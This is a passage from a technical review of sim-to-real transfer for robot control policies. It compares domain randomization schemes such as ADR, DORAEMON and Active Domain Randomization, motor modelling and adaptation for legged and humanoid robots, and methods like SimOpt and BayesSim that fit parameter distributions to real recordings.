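| GRU, a recurrent network similar to an LSTM | 0.37 |
| Policy trained on the test robot itself | 0.99 |

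The long-memory policy did better without a description of the robot's body than the short-memory policy did with one. The low GRU score shows that adding a recurrent network is not enough for good adaptation. The long-memory policy stayed upright for longer when it had more time to practise first, even with randomization ranges twice as wide as in training.

*RoboTTT* (2026) reports a similar benefit from longer histories in a large pretrained robot model. Extending the context from 1,000 to 8,000 steps raised the model's task-completion score by 63%. However, the model updates some of its weights during use, so it does not rely on implicit adaptation alone.

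Liu and colleagues also ran their policy on real robots. When they locked one knee of a four-legged Unitree Go2, it tipped forwards, then shifted its weight and walked on three legs after two to three seconds. In another demonstration, a robot standing on two legs without ankle motors fell on the first attempt and walked stably on the third. A noise filter could hardly explain this improvement, because smoothing recent readings would not help after a fall and a restart. But they reported no success rates for these demonstrations and no comparison with the memory erased between attempts, so chance could account for some of the improvement. Training the policy took about 500 times as much computation as training one for a single robot.

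## Other rules for widening the ranges: box pushing and cheaper hands

ADR is only one way to widen a training range, and it is limited to drawing each parameter uniformly between two edges, independently of the others. It also needs a lot of simulation because it tests one edge at a time. With OpenAI's settings, moving both edges of 17 parameters by one step takes at least 34 × 240 = 8,160 edge episodes, plus about as many ordinary ones.

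ADR also assumes that the widest range a policy can learn is a good one to train on, which isn't guaranteed. A very wide range can include many simulators that resemble no real robot, and training in those may make the policy worse in the realistic ones.

### Widening above a success floor

Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, proposed a method called DORAEMON that does away with edge tests. The engineer sets outer limits for each parameter and decides what counts as a successful episode. Within those limits, the program draws each parameter from a beta distribution, which can take any shape from a narrow peak to a flat line. Training starts with narrow peaks and then aims to

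maximize H(ν) subject to P(success) ≥ α

where ν is the distribution of simulators, H is its entropy (how spread out it is) and α is the lowest acceptable success rate. Each round works as follows:

1. Draw K simulators from the current distribution, run the policy once in each and record whether it succeeds.
2. Train the policy on these episodes.
3. If the success rate is below α, find the nearby distribution with the highest estimated success. If that is still below α, adopt it and start the next round.
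4. Otherwise, adopt the nearby distribution with the highest entropy whose estimated success is at least α.

"Nearby" means that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, stays below a set limit.

The success estimates need no new episodes, because the program reweights the ones it already has:

estimated success = (1/K) · Σ sₖ · ν_new(ξₖ) / ν_old(ξₖ)

Here sₖ is 1 if the policy succeeded in simulator ξₖ and 0 if it failed. As an invented example, suppose friction is low in 8 of 10 episodes and high in 2, matching the current probabilities of 80% and 20%. The policy succeeds in 7 of the low-friction episodes and 1 of the high-friction ones. To estimate its success at 60% low and 40% high, each low-friction success counts 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 times and each high-friction success counts 0.4/0.2 = 2 times:

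(7 × 0.75 + 1 × 2) / 10 = 0.725

With a floor of 0.7, the rule accepts this change but would reject an even split, which has an estimated success of 0.69. Each change has to be small because the further the distribution moves, the more the estimate depends on a few heavily weighted episodes, just two in this example.

In DORAEMON, every episode helps update every parameter, whereas an edge episode in ADR helps update only one edge. The success rate also reflects the combinations of parameters that occur in training. But DORAEMON still draws the parameters independently, so it can't rule out heavy objects on slippery tables while still allowing each separately.

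Tiboni and colleagues set α to 0.5 and found that stricter floors kept the distribution too narrow and made the policies generalize worse. Some failures are also unavoidable in a wide range. In their simplest test, a cart had to hold its position on a slope of unknown angle, and on the steepest slopes its motor was too weak for any policy to succeed. A lower floor let more of these impossible slopes into training, but the policies still learned to hold the cart in place on all the feasible ones.

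### Pushing a box with an unknown centre of mass

In the hardware test, a seven-jointed Panda arm had to push a 10 cm box to within 3 cm of a target. The box's centre of mass could be off to one side, which made the box turn unpredictably. Training randomized 17 parameters: the box's mass, friction and centre of mass, and the damping and friction of each joint. The policies received a short history of states and actions so they could adapt during a push.

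Tiboni and colleagues compared five ways of choosing the simulators, including LSDR, an earlier method that adjusts the training distribution so that the policy does well over a wide reference range. They trained ten policies with each method and ran each policy once in each of three real set-ups. To vary the set-ups, they moved steel bolts inside the box to shift its centre of mass and changed the tabletop to increase friction.

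| Training | Simulated success | Real success | Mean real distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 15.1% | 13.3% | 8.1 cm |
| Full range from the start | 0.02% | 0% | 23.3 cm |
| LSDR | 37.8% | 46.7% | 7.4 cm |
| ADR | 30.5% | 26.7% | 4.2 cm |
| DORAEMON | 66.6% | 60.0% | 2.7 cm |

DORAEMON succeeded in 18 of 30 real trials, LSDR in 14 and ADR in 8. DORAEMON's lead over ADR is unlikely to be due to chance, but its lead over LSDR could be. ADR's ranking also depends on the 3 cm threshold for success. Its pushes ended closer to the target on average than LSDR's, so many of them must have missed narrowly.

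Tiboni and colleagues attribute ADR's result to how slowly its ranges grew, which gave its policies too little variety in training. If so, the test shows that DORAEMON makes better use of a limited amount of simulation. It doesn't show that ADR would still lose after much longer training, and OpenAI trained its best ADR policies for months.

Policies trained on the full range from the start learned nothing useful, which supports widening the range gradually. However, the three adaptive methods began with joint friction around 0.1, where the task was easier. Uniform draws over the full range, 0.03 to 3, put a joint's friction below 0.1 only 2.4% of the time. The logarithmic draws that Peng and colleagues used for their arm would have done so 26% of the time and might have made the full range learnable.

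In one photographed run, the gripper touched the box lightly, which revealed the off-centre mass, and then moved sideways to push from a better position. The arm has to touch the box to push it anyway, so we would need to compare this policy with one that lacks the history to tell whether training rewarded the light touch for the information it gave.

The experiment is also direct evidence against making the ranges as wide as possible. As DORAEMON approached the widest distribution, its policies' success rate over the full range dropped sharply, and the best policies came from an intermediate stage. The same happened on two simulated walking and swimming tasks. Tiboni and colleagues therefore tested policies over the full range throughout training and kept the best. This worked because they had fixed the outer limits in advance, so those limits still mattered even though the method chose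 the distribution inside them.

### Seeking out difficult simulators

ADR and DORAEMON both stop widening the ranges when the policy fails. *Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) instead spends more training time where the policy has trouble. Its motivating example was a simulated spacecraft whose engine strength varied from 8 to 20, with weaker engines making landing harder. A policy trained only on strengths from 8 to 11 did better across the whole range than one trained evenly on all of it.

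Engineers rarely know in advance which simulators are difficult, so Active Domain Randomization learns to find them. A group of small networks proposes parameter settings within a given range. The robot's policy runs in each proposed simulator and in a reference simulator with default settings. A discriminator network learns to tell the two sets of recordings apart, and the proposing networks earn more reward when it can do so easily. An extra training term pushes these networks apart so that they don't all propose the same setting.

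On the spacecraft task, the proposals were spread about evenly for the first 650,000 steps and then concentrated on strong engines. Once the policy had learned to land with those, the proposals shifted to weak ones. The final policy landed well with engines on which a uniformly trained policy failed.

However, a robot can move differently in a simulator and still do well there. Even a perfect policy has to fire a weak engine for longer, so the discriminator could still recognize the recordings after the policy had nothing left to learn in that simulator.

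Simulators in which the task is impossible are a bigger problem. In their first experiments, Mehta and colleagues let the engine strength vary from 6 to 20. The proposals concentrated below 8, where landing was nearly impossible, and the policy became useless. Mehta and colleagues therefore raised the lower limit to 8 by hand. They point out that the failure did show which settings were causing trouble before anyone used a real robot. DORAEMON's success floor limits how many simulators with impossible tasks enter training.

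Mehta and colleagues ran 125 trials per method in each of several reaching and pushing conditions on a real Poppy Ergo Jr., a small 3D-printed arm. Active Domain Randomization matched or beat uniform sampling and gave more consistent results. The experiment tested whether it helps to train more on difficult simulators within a preset range. It therefore complements methods for setting the width of that range.

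### ADR on a cheaper hand

Three years after OpenAI's Rubik's cube work, *DeXtreme* showed that ADR could work with far fewer resources. NVIDIA researchers used an Allegro Hand, which has four fingers and costs about a tenth as much as the Shadow hand, and tracked the cube with three ordinary colour cameras. The policy trained for 2.5 days on eight GPUs, whereas OpenAI's work on the block had used 32 GPUs and 400 servers with 32 processor cores each. Much of the reduction came from simulating 16,384 hands at once on each GPU.

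The NVIDIA team started from moderate hand-set ranges and gave each parameter its own step size, which took more tuning but made training more stable. Each graphics processor also ran its own copy of ADR. The copies could widen different parameters first, which partly made up for testing one edge at a time.

Some ranges grew far beyond anything plausible. Cube friction started at 0.3 to 0.9 times its default and ended at 0.01 to 1.60 times, although no ordinary cube would have a hundredth of the default friction.

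The team ran ten trials of each policy on each of three days and counted how many target orientations the hand reached in a row.

| Training ranges | Training time | Mean on each day | Median of all 30 trials | Best trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 60 hours | 27.8, 26.6, 20.8 | 17 | 112 |
| Tuned by hand | 34 hours | 14.8, 11.9, 10.0 | 10 | 35 |

The ADR policy did about twice as well on average, and it could free the cube from positions where the other policy got stuck. But it had also trained for nearly twice as long, and the test compares only one policy from each approach. The team found that policies trained with identical settings but different random seeds performed quite differently on the real hand. Singh, Allshire and colleagues (2024) report the same for grasping in *DextrAH-RGB*, where repeated runs with similar scores in simulation transferred differently. So although thirty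 trials give a fair estimate of one policy's ability, they give a weak estimate of the method's.

The team also suspected that ADR's results depend on which ranges happen to widen first, and that ADR can improve a policy's tolerance of one parameter while reducing its tolerance of another. The team offered these as observations and did not test them.

### Better exploration widens the ranges too

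*EigenDEXplore* (Gupta, Lum and colleagues, 2026) kept *DeXtreme*'s task and ADR but changed how the hand explores. A learning robot tries new movements by adding random noise to its commands, usually to each joint separately. This rarely produces useful finger movements, which involve many joints at once. EigenDEXplore adds noise along directions in which human fingers tend to move together, which the researchers extracted from a large collection of videos. The policy can still move every joint independently.

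After 2 billion simulated steps, EigenDEXplore policies averaged 12.3 consecutive successes and ordinary ones 8.8 when tested under the same randomization, with five training runs each. On a real Allegro Hand, the averages were 11.90 and 8.45 over 40 trials each, but with only one policy per method.

EigenDEXplore also reached wider ranges earlier in training, using the same rule to widen them. How wide ADR's ranges become in a given amount of training therefore depends partly on how well the robot explores.

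### One difficulty number

Several recent systems adjust the ranges together rather than separately. In *DextrAH-RGB*, all the ranges that ADR controls start at hand-set values and widen toward hand-set final values whenever the policy does well enough. *AnyViewDex* (2026) uses a similar scheme with 50 difficulty levels.

Gupta, Shi and Yuan (2026), in *LUCID*, adapted the idea for a robot that learns tasks such as stirring and wiping from videos of people. One network predicts how the object should move next, and a policy trained in simulation makes a robot hand carry out the movement. Each of 20,480 simulated robots has a difficulty level from 0 to 10, which rises after a success and falls after a failure. The average level divided by 10 gives a single number, ρ, and each quantity under its control follows

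value = starting value + ρ · (final value − starting value)

Gravity, for example, starts at 0.0981 m/s², a hundredth of its real strength, and ends at 9.81. Meanwhile, the allowed error in the object's position shrinks from 7 to 4 cm, and random pushes on the object get stronger. At ρ = 0.5, gravity is 4.95 m/s² and the allowed error is 5.5 cm. The ranges for masses, frictions and motor properties don't depend on ρ, and the motor ranges are centred on values measured on the real robot.

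This is much simpler than ADR and needs no edge tests. The final stage combines full gravity, the strongest pushes and the tightest tolerances, which ADR's separate edge tests might never check together. Training the policy took a single consumer graphics card.

The simplification no longer serves ADR's original purpose of finding out how wide each range could be. Engineers again choose the final values by hand, and ρ only controls how quickly training reaches them. The simplification also ties unrelated difficulties together. If the policy can't yet cope with strong pushes, ρ stops rising and gravity stays weak too, even if the policy could already handle stronger gravity. ρ can also be misleading because it is an average. A value of 0.5 might mean that every robot is at level 5, or that half are at level 10 and half at 0.

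*HORIZON* (2026) widens one group of parameters at a time, such as contact conditions or body inertia, so that engineers can tell which group caused a failure. *DexMimicAnything* (2026) steadily increases its random forces between training iterations 2,000 and 12,000, whether or not the policy is succeeding.

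## Walking robots: when randomization is needed and when it is not

Experiments on legged robots cast doubt on the assumption, shared by ADR, DORAEMON and similar methods, that a wide training range is worth having. Between 2018 and 2020, some four-legged robots walked without any dynamics randomization, while others fell over even with it.

### Better motor models for Minitaur and ANYmal

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real*, trained policies for Minitaur, a small four-legged robot with eight motors. Training in the standard simulator produced only a slow walk, and the real robot fell immediately. They blamed the simulated motors, which reached their target angles more reliably than real ones can, and the simulator's lack of delay between a movement and its sensor reading. On the real robot, that delay was typically 15 to 19 ms for the neural network.

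Tan and colleagues took a Minitaur apart to weigh and measure its pieces. They wrote a new motor model, in which torque levels off at high currents, and delayed the policy's observations in simulation to match the delay on the real robot. Training then produced a gallop, which reached 1.34 m/s in simulation and 1.18 m/s on the robot.

Tan and colleagues used a trotting gait to test what had made the difference. They ran the best three policies from each version of training three times each on the robot. Policies from the original simulator did badly on the robot, even when training included random pushes. Policies from the corrected simulator, also trained with pushes, did about as well as in simulation. Both corrections to the simulator were necessary. He and Xu cite this work as evidence that dynamics randomization alone was not enough. However, the failed policies had trained with random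 pushes rather than random parameters, although Tan and colleagues found that the two had similar effects in other tests.

Randomization did help in the corrected simulator. The ranges added small safety margins around the measured values, such as 80 to 120% for mass. Inertia, which the team had only estimated, had a wider range of 50 to 150%. The best results came from combining randomization with a policy that received only four readings of the body's tilt and rotation. All nine runs on the real robot covered more than three metres without a fall.

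Tan and colleagues also measured return, calculated as the distance covered minus the energy used. Across a set of simulated tests, randomized policies had steadier returns but a lower average. Average-case training maximizes the average return over the training robots, and the test robots were a different group. Each test changed one parameter and left the others at their defaults, so the test robots were closer to the default robot than most of the training robots had been.

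ANYmal, a larger four-legged robot, was harder to model because its motors drive the joints through springs. For *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues spent more than a week tuning a conventional model without much success. They then trained a small neural network to predict each joint's torque from its velocity and position error now, 10 ms ago and 20 ms ago. They needed less than four minutes of recording because twelve identical joints sampled 400 times a second produced more than a million examples.

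On movements made by trained policies, the network's average torque error was 0.97 N·m, compared with 5.74 N·m for an ideal motor model, which assumes that any torque is delivered instantly. When policies were trained with the ideal motor model or the conventional one, ANYmal shook violently and could not take a single step. With policies trained on the learned model, it ran at 1.5 m/s, 25% faster than its previous record, and got up from all nine fallen positions the team tried.

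Hwangbo and colleagues also trained on 30 versions of the robot, with masses varied by up to 15% and centres of mass by up to 2 cm. They did not report a policy trained without this variation, so its contribution is unknown. The policies kept working for more than three months, during which the robot's equipment changed by about 2 kg and one new drive had a spring three times as stiff. OpenAI's hand policy, by contrast, lost most of its ability after a year of hardware changes.

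Engineers still combine the two methods. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) varied friction, body mass and other quantities by 5 to 20% for a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot. It reports significant trouble with transfer before a learned motor model was added.

### Laikago without randomization

*Learning Agile Robotic Locomotion Skills by Imitating Animals* (2020) describes policies for Laikago, another four-legged robot, that needed a few trials on the real robot to adapt. In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020), Xie, Da and colleagues then got a Laikago to walk without dynamics randomization or adaptation. It could trot, moving diagonally opposite legs together, and pace, moving both legs on one side together.

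Their policy adjusted a rough, pre-written gait. It output a target angle for each joint, which a motor controller converted into torque:

torque = k_p · (target angle − actual angle) − k_d · joint velocity

The gain k_p sets how stiffly the joint pulls towards its target. Xie and colleagues used a low gain of 40 N·m per radian. They also gave the policy an estimate of the body's velocity, calculated from the robot's motion sensors, joint angles and foot contacts.

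To measure how much error these policies could tolerate, the researchers increased one disturbance at a time until the robot could no longer balance for ten seconds. The trotting policies tolerated about 9 kg of extra mass and 17 ms of delay in simulation, and the one tested on hardware tolerated 10 kg and 16 ms. Pacing transferred less well, with the limit on extra mass falling from 20 kg in simulation to 8 kg on hardware. Still, the limits were far beyond the likely errors. The manufacturer's figure for body mass was typically accurate to within 5%, and the robot's actual delay was usually under 4 ms.

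Xie and colleagues then tried two design choices closer to those of the earlier work. They removed the velocity estimate from the pacing policy and raised the trotting policy's gain to 160. They trained each version with and without randomization of mass, inertia, gain and delay. The limits in the table are averages over three simulated policies.

| Policy | Extra mass | Delay | Sideways push | Real robot |
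|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace, original design | 20 kg | 17 ms | 43 N | Walked |
| Pace, no velocity estimate | 18 kg | 12 ms | 22 N | Failed |
| The same, randomized | 9 kg | 38 ms | 13 N | Failed |
| Trot, original design | 9 kg | 17 ms | 50 N | Walked |
| Trot, stiff gain | 18 kg | 17 ms | 18 N | Failed |
| The same, randomized | 8 kg | 41 ms | 12 N | Failed |

Randomization more than doubled the tolerance for delay, of which the real robot had very little, and the policies coped with less extra mass and weaker pushes. (The 18 kg for the stiff trot is uncertain, because its three policies differed widely.)

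It also did not fix the causes of failure. The pacing robot without a velocity estimate often fell sideways because it could not control its sideways speed. Adding sideways pushes to training did not help, since the policy still had no velocity estimate.

With a stiff gain, the robot reacted badly when a foot landed earlier or later than expected. If the ground stops a joint 0.1 radians short of its target, the controller adds 4 N·m of unwanted torque at a gain of 40 and 16 N·m at a gain of 160. With a soft gain, the joints lag well behind their targets and the policy in effect sets forces, which makes it less sensitive to exactly when the foot lands.

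Xie and colleagues concluded that randomization is "neither necessary nor sufficient" in some settings. On the Laikago robot, adding randomization to the original design cut the top trotting speed from 1.1 to 0.9 m/s, both in simulation and on the robot. But when they deliberately added delay, randomizing that one parameter up to 20 ms raised the longest delay the policy could tolerate from 17 to 32 ms, again in both. They recommend using simulation to find which errors a policy can't tolerate, and randomizing only those.

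The result covers moderate gaits on one type of robot, and the hardware robustness tests used one policy per gait. Training also still included some randomness, because the learning algorithm explored by adding noise to the target angles, with a standard deviation of about 0.08 radians. At a gain of 40, this noise produces random torques of about 3 N·m, so the training partly resembled random force injection.

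### A teacher that sees the ground

On rough ground, friction and height change with every step, so an engineer can't measure one correct value in advance. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) trained ANYmal to walk over such ground without cameras. They kept the learned motor model, randomized friction and disturbances, and generated random hills, steps and stairs.

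A policy that received only recent sensor readings failed to learn in this setting, even to balance. Lee and colleagues therefore used teacher-student training, which has two stages:

1. A teacher policy learns by reinforcement learning with information available only in the simulator, including the ground's height at nine points around each foot, the contact forces and the friction. It compresses this information into a short vector l̄ and chooses an action ā.
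2. A student policy receives only the robot's own sensor readings, with a two-second history. It learns to produce the same vector and action by minimizing (ā − a)² + (l̄ − l)², where a and l are its own outputs.

During the second stage, the student controls the simulated robot while the teacher supplies the correct actions, so the student also learns what to do after its own mistakes. The teacher chooses these actions using information available only in the simulator, which Peng and colleagues had instead given to their critic.

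The training program favoured terrain on which the policy made good progress between 50% and 90% of the time. In simulation, teachers trained this way crossed the test terrain more often than teachers trained on uniformly random terrain, because too much of the random terrain was ground they couldn't yet cross. Unlike ADR, this method also moves training away from conditions that have become too easy.

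The student's memory mattered most when something unexpected happened. On smooth slopes, a two-second history was little better than a single reading. Under a sideways push of 50 N, the longer history reduced the robot's drift by 35.5%, and it also let the robot climb higher steps. The real robot showed a reflex that nobody had programmed. If a front foot hit a step, the robot lifted that foot as high as 22.5 cm on the next stride, compared with about 13 cm on flat ground.

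Outdoors, ANYmal crossed moss at 0.45 m/s and mud at 0.34 m/s. An earlier hand-designed controller reached about 0.20 m/s on both and often fell. In a US government contest for underground robots, two ANYmals completed four one-hour missions without a fall. A robot carrying 10 kg climbed steps of up to 13.4 cm, although its training had not included such a load.

The policy walked on mud and snow, which were structural mismatches because all the simulated ground was rigid. This is strong evidence that training in a varied simulator can prepare a robot for effects the simulator doesn't include. It is unclear how much of the success came from randomization, because the outdoor comparison was with a different kind of controller.

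### Rapid Motor Adaptation

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) used a similar two-stage method, Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), on the Unitree A1, a relatively cheap four-legged robot weighing 12 kg. In RMA, the second stage only trains a model to estimate the robot's situation, and the original policy still chooses the actions.

In the first phase, the simulator supplies 17 true values, e: the load's mass and position, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction and the local height of the ground. An encoder network μ compresses them into eight numbers, z, which the policy π receives together with the robot's current state x and its previous action:

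z = μ(e)

aₜ = π(xₜ, aₜ₋₁, z)

Reinforcement learning trains both networks together, so z comes to contain whatever helps the robot walk.

In the second phase, a third network, the adaptation module, learns to compute an estimate ẑ of z from the last half second of states and actions by minimizing ‖ẑ − z‖². This is possible because a joint's response to a command depends on things like load and friction. As in Lee and colleagues' method, the simulated robot walks using the module's own estimates, so the training data include the states that bad estimates lead to. On the real robot, the policy runs 100 times a second and the module updates its estimate about 10 times a second.

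Kumar and colleagues compared several versions in simulation, with test ranges slightly wider than the training ranges and conditions that changed during each episode.

| Policy | Success |
|---|---|
| Given the true z | 76.2% |
| RMA | 73.5% |
| Plain randomization, without z | 62.4% |
| Estimating all 17 values | 56.5% |
| RMA with the adaptation module removed | 52.1% |

Estimating eight numbers worked better than estimating all 17, probably because some differences don't affect what the policy should do. For example, a heavier load and weaker motors might both require larger commands, so the policy wouldn't need to distinguish between them. Byrd and colleagues found a benefit from estimating the physical parameters themselves, but each of their tasks had only one hidden parameter.

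On the real A1, Kumar and colleagues usually ran five trials per condition. The robot had trained with loads of up to 6 kg but carried up to 12 kg, its own weight, with a high success rate. Without the adaptation module, it rarely fell but stopped moving forward with more than 8 kg. With the module, it crossed uneven foam and a memory-foam mattress every time and an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs. It also stepped down 15 cm in 80% of trials. In one run on the plastic, the module's estimate changed when the feet began to slip and kept its new value while the robot was on the sheet.

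Removing the module showed that the estimate affects how the real robot walks. OpenAI did not have this kind of evidence for its hand. But the comparison favors RMA, because the remaining policy had learned to rely on an input that was now missing. In simulation, that policy did worse than one trained with plain randomization from the start. Kumar and colleagues did not test the plain-randomization policy on the real robot because they wanted to avoid damaging it, so the size of RMA's advantage over that policy on hardware is unknown.

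Adaptation doesn't fully prevent wide randomization ranges from making a policy conservative. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai and colleagues found that RMA trained over wide ranges still walked conservatively when they tested it in a second simulator with a 15 kg load.

### Humanoids in 2025 and 2026

Humanoid makers now use randomization routinely. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training one policy on thousands of simulated Figure 02 robots, each with different physical parameters. The simulated robots met varied terrain, changes in motor behaviour, trips, slips and shoves. On the real robot, a fast feedback loop measures the joint torques and corrects them for errors in the motor model. Figure showed ten robots walking with the same network and no individual tuning. Differences between robots are another reason to randomize, since careful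 measurements of one won't exactly fit the next. But Figure published no failure rates and no comparison with an unrandomized policy, and the torque feedback may account for much of the success.

*CROSSBFM* (Do, Phuong and colleagues, 2026) gives a set of randomization ranges typical of current work. Its system transfers a repertoire of movements from one humanoid to others, and the paper lists the same ranges for three robots of different sizes.

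| Quantity | Training range |
|---|---|
| Mass added to the pelvis | −3 to +3 kg |
| Pelvis centre of mass | ±2.5 cm front to back, ±5 cm sideways and vertically |
| Motor controller gains | 0.8 to 1.2 times default |
| Foot friction coefficient | 0.3 to 1.2 |
| Error in joint angle sensors | ±0.01 radians |
| Motor delay | 0 to 20 ms |
| Pushes, every 1 to 3 s | Up to 0.5 m/s along each horizontal axis |

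Most of these ranges are much narrower than those in Peng and colleagues' puck experiment. On one real humanoid following five recorded movements, the joints were off by 0.221 radians on average, compared with 0.202 in simulation. Do and colleagues didn't report a policy trained without randomization.

Other teams use similar ranges. *RPL* (2026) and *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026) give the same limits for the centre of mass. *RPL* also uses a friction range of 0.5 to 1.25, which Tan and colleagues chose in 2018 for Minitaur's rubber feet on carpet. These matches suggest that teams often reuse ranges that have worked before. He and Xu also describe the choice of ranges as largely empirical.

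A randomization range chosen for one robot may not suit another. Cha and colleagues compared three sets of ranges on their humanoid and found a forward-speed error of 0.35 m/s with narrow ranges, 0.20 m/s with intermediate ones and 0.27 m/s with wide ones. *HuMBLE* (2026) describes randomizing joint friction for the Atlas humanoid because its ankle linkages tend to stick. On a Unitree G1, the first version of the final policy held the ankles too stiffly, so the team added rough terrain to expose the simulated ankles to a wider range of angles and impacts. The rough terrain came only in the second half of the teacher's training, after the policy had learned the intended style of movement on flat ground.

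### What separates the robots

Laikago's unrandomized policies tolerated about 17 ms of delay, and the robot had less than 4 ms, which left a large margin. Minitaur's delay was 15 to 19 ms, so a policy with the same tolerance would have been close to failure. The comparison is inexact because the robots differ so much, but it explains how both teams could be right. Xie and colleagues themselves name Minitaur and ANYmal as robots that needed extra randomization or modelling.

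Engineers can widen that margin by measuring the robot more accurately or by training the policy to tolerate more error. Measurement is often better for a fixed quantity because it doesn't make the robot slower. But a single measured value isn't enough when the quantity changes during use, as friction, loads and terrain do, or when one policy has to run on many robots. The A1, for example, could walk on a wooden floor without its adaptation module, even though the simulator hadn't been calibrated, but it needed the module to keep moving with a heavy load.

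Both approaches depend on the simulator containing the important effects. According to *Towards bridging the gap* (2025), randomization needs little real data but assumes an accurate model of the robot's rigid parts. Random pushes did not make up for the missing delay and poor motor model in Minitaur's simulator, and a conventional motor model was not enough for ANYmal. Lee and colleagues' robot coped with mud, which it had never encountered in simulation, but only with an accurate motor model already in the simulator.

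Two-legged robots probably have less margin for error, because they fall more easily. The clearest evidence comes from Siekmann and colleagues' work on the two-legged robot Cassie, which walked far more reliably with policies trained with randomization than with those trained without it.

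## Fitting the randomized ranges to real measurements

Tan and colleagues measured Minitaur's parts but used their own judgment to decide how far to randomize around the measurements. Recordings of the real robot can also help with that decision. Several methods use them to fit a probability distribution over the simulator parameters ξ, then train a policy in simulators whose parameters are sampled from that distribution.

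### Why fit a distribution

Fitting a range of values accounts for limited and noisy measurements, though a single best-fitting value would be simpler. Suppose one test push measures a box's friction coefficient with a typical error of 0.1. Averaging 25 independent pushes reduces the error to 0.1/√25 = 0.02. If the average is 0.50, the true value could easily be 0.48 or 0.52, and a policy trained only at 0.50 has not been trained at either value.

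More pushes would narrow that range, but they can't correct a simulator with the wrong equations. Suppose a real joint has friction of 0.2 when it turns one way and 0.4 when it turns the other, while the simulator has only one coefficient per joint. The best single value, 0.3, is wrong in both directions. Drawing values from 0.2 to 0.4 trains the policy on both amounts of friction, though never in the same episode. Randomizing parameters can therefore compensate, roughly, for some errors in the simulator's equations.

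### Correcting the distribution after each round of real runs

Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, fitted the distribution in a loop called SimOpt. It starts from a fairly narrow Gaussian distribution over the parameters and repeats these steps:

1. Train a policy on simulators drawn from the current distribution.
2. Run the policy on the real robot three times, recording the joint angles and the position of the object.
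3. Draw 9,600 settings of ξ, run the same policy in each of those simulators, and measure how much each simulated run differs from the real ones.
4. Shift the distribution towards the settings with the smallest differences, but only by a limited amount. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several times with the same real recordings.
5. Go back to step 1 with the new distribution.

In symbols, step 4 is

minimize E[ D(simulated run, real run) ], with ξ drawn from p_new, subject to KL(p_new ‖ p_old) ≤ ε

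D adds up the absolute and squared differences over the run, after some smoothing to allow for small timing errors. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which DORAEMON also uses to limit its steps. SimOpt needs a limit because the policy has trained only on simulators from the old distribution. In simulators far outside that distribution, the policy may behave so erratically that comparing its motion with the real robot's would help little in estimating the parameters.

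SimOpt can use incomplete recordings of the real robot. In one of the two tasks, an ABB Yumi arm had to swing a peg hanging from a soft rope into a hole tilted at 45 degrees. The cameras could track the peg but not the bend of the rope, so the simulator could not be set to the rope's exact state at each moment. SimOpt only needs to start the simulated run from a similar position and let the policy act. It also doesn't need reward measurements from the real robot, because all the training happens in simulation.

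The distribution for the peg task covered 35 parameters of the rope, peg, hole and arm. The first policy missed the hole. After one round of fitting, the peg came much closer but didn't go in. After two rounds, the robot succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. In the second task, a Franka Panda arm had to open a cabinet drawer. Its first policy reached the handle and began to pull, but it tilted the gripper and pushed so hard with one finger that the grip opened. After one round, it opened the drawer in all 20 trials. The fitting took six real runs for the peg and three for the drawer. Training took 7 minutes per round for the peg and 22 for the drawer, on a cluster of 64 GPUs.

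These are very small amounts of robot time. But Chebotar and colleagues describe the first policies' failures without giving success rates, and they didn't test a policy trained only at the fitted means. The experiments show that correcting the simulator helped, but not how much of the benefit came from moving the distribution's centre rather than from its spread.

"Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop: Adapting Simulation Randomization with Real World Experience" compares SimOpt with wide ranges only in simulation. When the cabinet's sideways position varied with a standard deviation of 2 cm, ordinary randomization produced a policy that opened the drawer. At 10 cm, the policy reached the handle but didn't open the drawer. SimOpt started with a narrow distribution and shifted it to match a cabinet 15 cm away in three rounds and one 22 cm away in five. However, the wide-range policies were trained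 for only 200 iterations, and their inputs included the handle's position, so longer training might have let them adjust to where the cabinet was.

### Parameters that recordings cannot separate

During the peg task, the compliance and damping of the arm's joints became correlated in SimOpt's distribution. Chebotar and colleagues explain that the two have roughly opposite effects, so extra damping can make up for too much compliance. Many combinations of the two therefore match the recordings about equally well.

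In some systems the match is exact. Suppose a motor turns a command u into a force k·u, which accelerates a mass m:

a = k·u / m

A robot with k = 1 and m = 2 accelerates exactly like one with k = 2 and m = 4 under any command. Recordings of commands and motion, however many, can therefore show only that k/m is 0.5, not the individual values of k and m. Statisticians call k and m unidentifiable from such data.

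This does no harm as long as the task depends only on k/m. But if the robot picks up a 1 kg load, its acceleration becomes k·u/(m + 1), which is 0.33u for the first pair and 0.40u for the second. A fit that returned only one pair could match every recording perfectly and still be wrong by about 20% on the new task. To address this, engineers can either keep both pairs in the training distribution or collect a recording with a known 1 kg load attached. That one recording would separate the two parameters, because k/m and k/(m + 1) together determine both.

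The shape of the distribution matters too. All the plausible pairs lie on the line k = m/2, so the recordings fix k/m at 0.5. If the program draws k from 1 to 2 and m from 2 to 4 independently, k/m varies from 0.25 to 1, and the policy trains on many robots that the data rule out. SimOpt's Gaussian can stretch along such a line because it includes correlations, but ADR and DORAEMON can't fit the line because they draw every parameter independently.

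Ramos, Possas and Fox (2019), in *BayesSim*, set out to keep every plausible setting. They start from a prior distribution, such as equal probability for all friction values from 0.1 to 1.0, and apply Bayes' rule:

posterior(ξ given the recording) ∝ prior(ξ) × probability of the recording given ξ

A simulator can generate recordings for any ξ, but it doesn't provide a formula for the last term. BayesSim avoids needing one by learning the posterior from examples. The program draws many values of ξ from the prior, runs a fixed policy in each simulator, and reduces each run to a short summary, such as the average change in each state variable and how those changes relate to the actions. A network then learns to map a summary to a probability distribution over ξ by maximizing

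(1/N) · Σ log q(ξₙ given xₙ)

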